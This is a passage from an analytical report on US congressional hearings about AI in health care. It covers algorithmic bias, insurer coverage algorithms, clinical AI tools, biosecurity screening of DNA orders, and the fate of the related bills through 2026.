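| White patient | 4 | $2,500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Black patient, equally ill | 4 | $1,750 | $7,000 | No |
| Black patient, more ill | 6 | $1,750 | $10,500 | Yes |

A Black patient with five conditions would also miss the cutoff, at $8,750, even though the White patient qualified with four. All three predictions could be perfectly accurate. If the program selected people by their number of conditions, it would treat the two equally ill patients alike.

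Obermeyer and three colleagues documented this effect in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* in 2019. They compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. They calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not have closed the gap.

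This was much stronger evidence than most witnesses offered, because it measured the harm in thousands of patients and identified the cause. Obermeyer told the committee that he then worked unpaid with the company's engineers to build a much less biased version, but he didn't know whether the company was still selling the original.

The hearing's figure of 100 million patients still suffering discrimination is less reliable. Obermeyer estimated that in 2019, algorithms of this type affected decisions about 150 million patients a year. Senator Wyden then asked him whether 100 million was a fair figure for patients still suffering discrimination. Obermeyer replied only that he believed the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence that companies had withdrawn them. Wyden then told colleagues that 100 million was Obermeyer's judgment.

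It was Wyden's own guess. Even the figure of 150 million seems to count everyone the algorithms assessed, including White patients and people too healthy to need extra help. Far fewer people would have lost a place because of bias.

Other groups had even less evidence to rely on. Mark Sendak of Duke University, who co-leads the Health AI Partnership network, said researchers had barely studied bias against disabled people. Wyden described Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, whose home care hours fell by 40% after an algorithm reassessed her Medicaid benefits. Mello warned Wyden's investigators not to judge Medicaid algorithms by how many decisions patients overturned, because people on Medicaid rarely appeal.

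### The benefits and the evidence for them

Obermeyer was also the most enthusiastic witness about AI's potential. About 300,000 Americans a year die from sudden cardiac death, often because of a dangerous heart rhythm. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back to a normal rhythm, but doctors struggle to predict who needs one, and up to a third of patients who get one never use it. Obermeyer and colleagues in the United States and Sweden had trained a model to estimate the risk of sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

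He said the model performed far better than current methods, but his testimony included no accuracy figures and no trial in which doctors used it to choose patients. He told senators that the deaths were preventable, but in his written statement he wrote only that many of them were. The idea is promising but was still at the research stage in February 2024.

Katherine Baicker, a health economist and provost of the University of Chicago, made a similar argument about medicine in general. She said doctors give some patients care they don't need and fail to give it to others who do, so better predictions could improve health without simply increasing spending. She cited a study, co-written by Obermeyer, which found that emergency doctors tested too many low-risk patients for heart attacks and related conditions, and too few high-risk ones. The result shows room for improvement, but not that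 hospitals using a predictive model would achieve it.

Sendak described Sepsis Watch, a system in daily use at Duke that monitors adults in the emergency department. A central team of nurses follows up its warnings with the patients' doctors. He said it had "dramatically improved" sepsis care, but he cited a newspaper article for that claim.

Christopher Longhurst, chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, told the House health subcommittee on 29 November 2023 about a sepsis model that his hospital had built and trained to answer "I don't know" when its confidence was low. In the study he cited, published in 2024, the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model was introduced. The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other improvements in care could explain some of the fall.

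Longhurst also described a tool that looked for COVID pneumonia on chest X-rays when tests were scarce. It influenced doctors' decisions for one in five emergency patients in the study. The hospital switched it off at the end of 2020, once ordinary testing was common. He cited a review of more than 9,000 studies of AI and COVID, only four of which had measured what happened to patients.

Several witnesses thought the most immediate benefit would be less paperwork. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, said the company's early uses of AI were mostly meant to give clinicians more time. David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins hoped AI would also improve access to care and reduce disparities. Nguyen (2023), a physician who led AI work at the health company Transcarent, said generative AI could already handle forms and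 summaries. He also suggested the principle that AI should never decide to deny necessary care.

Keith Sale, a Kansas surgeon, had tried software that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. He told the HELP subcommittee that electronic records had once added two to four hours to the end of his clinic day, but now added 30 to 45 minutes.

Sale also gave an example of a tool writing "cholelithiasis", or gallstones, where he would expect tonsillitis. He could trace the mistake and correct it. Mello doubted that busy doctors would always edit AI drafts so carefully, because people tend to trust a computer's output too much. Checking every line lowers the risk of error but also reduces the time saved.

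### AI and biological threats

Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned the HELP subcommittee that AI could make it easier to recreate extinct viruses or to design new ones capable of starting a pandemic. He said early studies that outside researchers had described to him were "quite worrying", but he did not give their results.

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, and might order synthetic DNA or RNA from a company to do so. Inglesby wanted Congress to let HHS require every US buyer to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Biden's executive order applied only to organizations with federal research funding, apparently because the executive branch had no power over other buyers. According to Inglesby, the industry supported regulation because careful companies were paying for checks that competitors could skip.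 But about 60% of the market was outside North America, so an American law would leave much of it uncovered.

He also asked for a rapid assessment of whether Biden's order adequately addressed the most serious biological risks. Third, he asked Congress to require developers of high-risk models to test them for dangerous abilities, with a government agency auditing the results. He wanted this done before developers released a model's files openly, because nobody can recall them afterward.

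### What the witnesses asked for

Most of the proposals for hospitals relied on Medicare funding. A hospital must meet Medicare's conditions of participation to receive payment from the program, so a new condition would apply to almost every hospital without the need for a new regulator. Mello wanted hospitals to have a process for vetting AI tools before use and a plan for monitoring them afterward. She advised Congress not to write detailed technical standards into law, because they would soon be out of date. Instead, she wanted Congress to give agencies clear authority to set standards, since courts were increasingly skeptical of agencies that acted without such authority.

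Sendak supported using Medicare's conditions but warned that most hospitals couldn't meet demanding ones. Many had little or no spare money and depended on their record vendors for technical expertise. He proposed that experienced centers help poorer hospitals choose and monitor AI tools, and he wanted federal money for training and equipment. Congress had paid for similar help with electronic records about 15 years earlier, through 62 regional centers.

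Sendak said every health care organization needed to be able to oversee AI locally. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a physician, replied that a small rural hospital "isn't going to do it". Mello suggested letting outside bodies, such as the proposed assurance labs, do the more technical testing. Longhurst preferred local audits, perhaps as part of the accreditation inspections that hospitals undergo every three years, because a tool's performance depends on where and how people use it.

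Outside testing and vetting by hospitals can work together. An outside tester can find that a model performs badly for Black or rural patients, while only the hospital can find out that its nurses ignore the model's alerts. But a vetting requirement without technical help would probably lead poorer hospitals to avoid AI or to fill out the paperwork without much checking.

Obermeyer proposed that developers state exactly what an algorithm predicts, so that nobody could sell a prediction of cost as a measure of need. Someone independent would then test the algorithm on new data and report the results separately for different groups of patients. This would have caught the problem he found in 2019 without requiring companies to reveal how their software works. He disclosed in his written statement that he had cofounded Dandelion Health, which offers such testing for free. He also wanted Medicare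 to pay for AI according to the health benefits it produced.

Huberty wanted patients to be able to see how an insurer's algorithm worked. She also wanted compensation for patients wrongly denied coverage, and penalties for the insurers and their contractors. She said that an insurer that loses an appeal currently pays only what it already owed. As long as that is true and few patients appeal, an insurer can save money even when many of its denials are wrong.

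## Where did the parties disagree, and what became of the bills?

Democrats on the three committees wanted new legal duties for the companies, hospitals and insurers that use health AI. Republicans mostly wanted HHS to adapt its existing rules, and they worried more about slowing the technology down. By mid-2026, Congress had enacted none of the resulting bills, including the one with the broadest bipartisan support, which would pay for AI tools rather than restrict them.

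### The Democratic case for new mandates

Senator Wyden based his case on Obermeyer's study of an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. He asked how such a flawed tool had come into general use and answered, "Nobody is home. Nobody is watching." Soon afterward in the Senate Finance Committee's record, he claimed that HHS did not "really oversee" such systems.

The claim left out the CMS rule already in force for Medicare Advantage. Two days before the hearing, CMS had sent Medicare Advantage insurers a memo explaining that they could not use AI to override the rules on medical necessity, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memo *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on September 3, 2025* (2025).

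Wyden was much closer to the truth about hospitals. When he spoke, OCR had proposed but not finalized its rule on discrimination by clinical tools, and HTI-1 had not taken effect. The FDA didn't review software that picks patients for extra help. General discrimination law applied to hospitals, but no HHS rule then in force required anyone to check an algorithm like the one Obermeyer studied.

Wyden also said that new rules from the FDA and ONC did not go far enough. He called them proposals, although ONC had published its final rule, HTI-1, eight weeks before. His criticism still applies to HTI-1, which required software developers to disclose how a tool performed but required nothing of the hospitals using it. Wyden wanted health systems to check regularly whether their tools worked as intended and whether they produced harmful bias.

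Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the history of social media to argue for regulating AI. In the Senate HELP Committee's record of the November 2023 hearing, he recalled that in 2012 Mark Zuckerberg had compared social media to the printing press. Markey said Congress left the companies to regulate themselves and teenagers suffered as a result. He wanted testing before hospitals used AI on patients, civil rights protections, and a say for health workers in how their employers used it.

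The comparison is imperfect, because medicine already had a device regulator and a health privacy law when AI arrived. Markey's tactical argument was stronger. After decades of writing telecommunications law, he had concluded that Congress protects "the little guys" only when large companies also want something from it. AI companies now wanted something, so he thought Congress should pass the protections at the same time as whatever they were asking for.

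### The Republican case for adapting what exists

Mike Crapo of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, thought Congress didn't yet know enough to write mandates. In *Opening Statement of Senator Mike Crapo*, Crapo (2024) warned that rigid, one-size-fits-all laws could stifle useful products and be out of date before they took effect. He preferred rules specific to each sector and matched to the risk of each tool, with technical help for rural and poorer hospitals.

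Crapo accepted some oversight, saying that improper denials "warrant government scrutiny" when insurers use algorithms to speed up their reviews. Michelle Mello proposed a duty to vet AI tools, with agencies setting the technical standards. Her proposal answers his objection about rigid laws fairly well, but not the objection that small hospitals couldn't afford to comply.

Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the HELP Committee, had made a similar case in a September 2023 white paper, *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI*. He argued that a single sweeping law would hold back innovation and that Congress should adapt existing frameworks to particular uses of AI. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican and a physician, entered the paper into the record of the November hearing.

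Marshall said that AI had been improving health care for about five decades "without much Government interference". But the FDA had authorized hundreds of the AI devices that Republicans were praising. The Republican-run House Energy and Commerce Committee presented the December 2023 hearing as partly about staying ahead of China.

Cassidy was less settled at the Finance hearing than in writing. He went through three ways of regulating medical AI that people had suggested to him. The first was to have AI check other AI, but the checker would need training data as good as the original's. The second was for Congress to set broad limits and let the courts work out the details, as it did with antitrust law in 1890, but a lawyer had told him that judges wouldn't understand the technology. The third, which he liked best, was to have a specialist body such as the American College of Cardiology vet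 the tools in its field. He conceded that a heart patient may also have diabetes and kidney disease, so the cardiologists might end up vetting everything.

The witnesses gave different answers. Mello doubted that medical societies could do the job and suggested assurance labs. Obermeyer compared his plan for independent testing to the way the FDA regulates drugs. Cassidy objected that every software update would need a new test, and Obermeyer replied that continuous monitoring could deal with that. Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers, which sells FDA-regulated AI, thought the FDA's existing framework was sufficient for such products.

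Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, distrusted the regulators more than the technology. He spent much of his time complaining that the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had withheld their analysis of reported side effects from COVID vaccines. He agreed that AI needed transparency but didn't expect government to provide it. He said the danger was "central control", and he wanted as many AI systems as possible monitoring each other, with doctors free to use their own judgment.

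Competition could expose a bad tool, but only if buyers can compare it with others. Mark Sendak had noted that many hospitals rely on their record vendors for technical expertise. Those hospitals have little ability to compare tools.

AAMC reported that many members of the House health subcommittee acknowledged in November 2023 that they needed more information before acting.

### Where the split was not partisan

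Both parties worried about bias, though often in different forms. At the same November hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce, raised the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. The measure multiplies each extra year of life by a score for the patient's health. A drug that gives ten more years of life produces ten QALYs for a patient in full health but six for one whose disability lowers the score to 0.6.

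An AI tool trained on data containing QALYs could therefore rank the disabled patient lower, even though both would live equally long. McMorris Rodgers told the hearing that such a tool would leave "our most vulnerable" behind (Axios, 2023). She raised this as a possibility and didn't claim that hospitals were using such tools. Her reasoning closely resembles Obermeyer's argument about cost, since both objected to what an algorithm measured, not to its accuracy.

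Cathy McMorris Rodgers was already sponsoring a bill to ban QALYs from federal programs. Axios (2023) reported that the issue was personal for her because her son has Down syndrome, and that some Democrats, including Anna Eshoo, were interested in the bill. The head of the patient group Families USA objected that the bill's broad wording would create a loophole for drug companies. The House narrowly passed the bill in February 2024, but it died in the Senate.

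Privacy divided the parties less. Health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but not most apps and websites that collect health information. McMorris Rodgers and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, had taken a national privacy bill through the committee in 2022, and she used the AI hearing to promote a national law again. Her next bill failed in June 2024, when the committee canceled a vote on it.

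Nearly everyone also said that doctors should make the final decision. McMorris Rodgers and health subcommittee chair Brett Guthrie didn't want AI to "supplant the clinical judgement of physicians" (*Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI*, Vote Smart). Senator Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat and former naval flight officer, said doctors should be the pilot and AI the copilot.

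This agreement is more limited than it sounds, because it doesn't settle which doctor should decide. Jim's own doctors wanted one thing, but according to the contractors, the insurer's reviewers decided on another.

### The bills

Wyden and Markey used the hearings to promote three bills they had already introduced. All three expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills will expire then too.

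| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Introduced | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Before the hearings** | | | | |
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Markey (D), Budd (R) | Have HHS assess whether AI could help create biological or chemical weapons | July 2023 | Expired |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Markey (D), Eshoo (D) | Have HHS require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen for misuse | July 2023 | Expired |
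| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Wyden (D), Booker (D), Clarke (D) | Have the Federal Trade Commission require companies to assess their algorithms | September 2023; first version 2019 | Expired |
| **After the hearings** | | | | |
| Health Tech Investment Act | Rounds (R), Heinrich (D); Joyce (R) in the House | Guarantee separate Medicare payment for certain AI services | April 2025; House, November 2025 | Senate bill in committee, June 2026 |
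| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 | Wyden (D), Clarke (D) | As in the earlier version | June 2025; House, September 2025 | In committee, August–September 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) | Have the Commerce Department regulate synthetic DNA | January 2026 | In committee, June 2026 |

The Algorithmic Accountability Act covers automated decisions about health care, jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, has supported it since 2019. The bill would require companies to study the effects of their own systems, which might have led the seller of the algorithm Obermeyer studied to notice that cost was a poor measure of need. But these assessments would still rely largely on the company's own account, and Obermeyer had told senators not to take developers' word for how well their products worked.

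The bill is also poorly suited to hospitals. It relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose authority generally doesn't extend to nonprofits, including many American hospitals. Wyden seems to have recognized that the bill wouldn't be enough, since he said Medicare and Medicaid needed the same protections. His own committee could have written those protections, whereas the FTC bill went to the Commerce Committee, where he had no seat.

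The Algorithmic Accountability Act has not attracted Republican sponsors. All eight senators who introduced the 2025 version were Democrats, according to U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), as were all 31 House sponsors listed in LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. LegiScan still listed the Senate bill as pending in committee in September 2026.

The parties agreed on studying AI's biosecurity risks but were slower to agree on a mandate. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, joined Markey on the risk assessment bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the bill would have directed HHS's emergency preparedness office to assess how AI might help someone develop new pathogens or weapons, and to include the results in the national health security strategy. Budd and Markey paired it with a second bill, under which HHS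 would write a strategy for responding to such threats (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*). A database of AI laws lists the assessment bill as defunct (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*).

Markey introduced the Senate's gene synthesis bill the same day without a co-sponsor. The *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) would have required HHS to make DNA suppliers, and the makers of machines that produce DNA, screen for misuse, and to verify that they did. Anyone receiving federal money could have bought only from verified suppliers, and violators could have lost their research funding. The bill covered any company making DNA for delivery to an American customer, so it would have applied to foreign suppliers if HHS could enforce it against them. HHS could have exempted some kinds of supplier after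 weighing the costs and benefits.

The House version went to a subcommittee on 21 July 2023 and got no further, according to Congress Docket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*. When Inglesby asked for mandatory screening that November, the bill that would have required it had not moved for more than three months.

The idea gained a Republican sponsor in January 2026, when Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would have the Commerce Department write the rules instead of HHS. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, traces the effort to Markey and Eshoo. The group says that in recent tests, several American companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A fragment isn't a working virus, but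 screening is supposed to catch such orders. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*).

### What the bipartisan groups recommended

While the committees were holding hearings, each chamber had a bipartisan group working on AI in general. In May 2024, Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. On health, they asked committees to consider laws that would support the use of AI while protecting patients, and that would give doctors and the public information about the data developers had used to train medical products. They also wanted HHS to have the tools to judge AI's benefits and risks, and asked Congress to examine how Medicare pays for AI.

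The House task force, led by California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, reported in December 2024. It recommended support for research, incentives for managing risks, standards for legal liability, and practices to make health AI safe, transparent and effective. It too wanted suitable ways of paying for AI.

Both groups left the hard choices to the committees. Almost anyone at the hearings could have supported "transparency" or "guardrails", because the disagreement was over who should have to provide them and what would happen to those who didn't. Payment was a more concrete subject, and the industry had clear goals for it.

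### How a company's request became a bill

In February 2024, Shen requested a separate Medicare payment for AI tools that analyze scans and other patient data. One of his company's products measures parts of the brain on an MRI and compares them with normal volumes, which can help a neurologist diagnose Alzheimer's disease. He said hospitals hesitated to buy such tools because CMS paid for them unpredictably.

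Senators from both parties were interested in how Medicare pays for AI. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, said Medicare was paying for fewer than 20 AI services, most of which had produced fewer than 1,000 claims nationally in 2023. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether it was the committee's job to tighten up CMS's approach, and Shen said yes. In April 2025, Blackburn joined Rounds and Heinrich, who helped write the roadmap, in introducing the *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025).

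The bill would guarantee AI services a place in Medicare's temporary payment groups for hospital outpatient care. Medicare sorts most hospital outpatient services into groups with similar costs and pays a set rate for each group. It puts services that are too new to have reliable cost data into the temporary groups.

| What Shen requested | What the bill says |
| --- | --- |
| Separate payment for five years, or "at least" five in a later answer | At least five years, and longer if Medicare lacks adequate claims data |
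| Payment based on costs reported by the manufacturer | Payment based on the manufacturer's reported costs, including subscriptions, staff and overhead |
| Coverage for FDA-cleared tools that help a physician make decisions | Coverage for FDA-cleared or approved tools that help a practitioner screen for, diagnose or treat disease |
| A formal basis for CMS's existing policy on paying for software | A requirement that HHS apply that policy |

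The bill included nearly everything Shen had asked for. Other device makers wanted the same thing, so this doesn't show that Siemens wrote it. In *Bipartisan Health Tech Investment Act Will Enhance Patient Access*, their trade association, AdvaMed, urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

The main objection is that Medicare could spend heavily on tools that don't help patients. If a company reported a cost of $800 for each scan its software analyzed, and hospitals used it on 10,000 Medicare patients a year, Medicare and those patients would pay about $40 million over five years, even if no study had shown that the analysis led to better treatment. HHS could adjust the rate, but the bill ties it to the manufacturer's own figures. FDA clearance doesn't show that a tool helps patients either, because most AI devices get it by resembling an older product.

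To avoid this, Obermeyer proposed paying for AI according to its health benefits, and he wanted government programs to use their buying power to demand better products. Katherine Baicker also preferred rewarding better results for patients to paying for each input.

Shen answered that wider use would produce the data needed to judge AI's value. He had a point, since a tool that nobody can afford will never build up much evidence. But the bill asks only for adequate claims data. Claims mostly show how often hospitals used a tool and what they charged, and they provide much less information about whether patients did better. Medicare already covers some new treatments on condition that hospitals collect evidence about results. Congress could attach the same condition here, but the bill as introduced doesn't include it.

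Three Republicans, including Obernolte, and three Democrats introduced the House version of the *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025) in November 2025. The Senate version was still in the Finance Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Health Tech Investment Act*.

### How positions moved after the change of administration

The House health subcommittee returned to AI on 3 September 2025, with Republicans now in charge of both HHS and Congress. It heard from five outside witnesses and nobody from HHS. The parties had largely swapped attitudes toward the department.

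Republicans accused HHS of overreach throughout 2024, but in 2025 the subcommittee's chair, Morgan Griffith of Virginia, praised the department's use of AI. In *Chairman H. Morgan Griffith Opening Statement*, Griffith (2025) commended CMS for using AI to find fraud and the FDA for using it to speed up reviews. He also called for "proper oversight" and said AI must not replace clinicians.

Diana DeGette of Colorado, the senior Democrat, called the hearing a distraction. She complained that the subcommittee had questioned only one of the administration's appointees all year, at a budget hearing, and demanded that it investigate Health Secretary Kennedy's vaccine policies and the firing of the CDC's director (DeGette (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). Pallone did discuss AI, criticizing the revocation of Biden's executive order and saying he was "extremely concerned" about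 the planned WISeR pilot (Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). In 2024, Democrats had wanted HHS to police insurers' algorithms, and by 2025 they also wanted to stop it from bringing similar ones into traditional Medicare.

Republicans also had doubts about AI in coverage decisions. A majority of the legislators urged caution or objected outright, according to AMCP's *Legislative Update* (2025), a summary by an association of managed care pharmacists. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, asked what guardrails prior authorization needed. Andrew Toy, who runs the Medicare Advantage insurer Clover Health, said AI should never deny care and that his company didn't use it for such decisions. Mello pointed out that commercial insurance plans lacked even the protections that applied to Medicare Advantage. In July 2026, despite these shared doubts, Senate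 Republicans defeated the attempt to end WISeR.

Some Republicans also sounded more open to new rules than Crapo or Marshall had. According to AMCP, Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked whether Congress should start to define high-risk categories of health AI, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked whether the law should hold developers accountable. Reports of teenagers who had harmed themselves after confiding in chatbots alarmed members of both parties, though the subject had barely come up in the earlier hearings. Guthrie, by then chair of the full committee, said it was working toward stronger guardrails.

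But nobody proposed a concrete framework. Joyce was the only member to mention specific legislation, the payment bill, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Mello told the subcommittee that most health care organizations and insurers did little to vet AI before using it, partly because the law didn't require them to. She suggested making oversight of AI a condition of taking part in Medicare, as she had to the Senate Finance Committee 19 months earlier.
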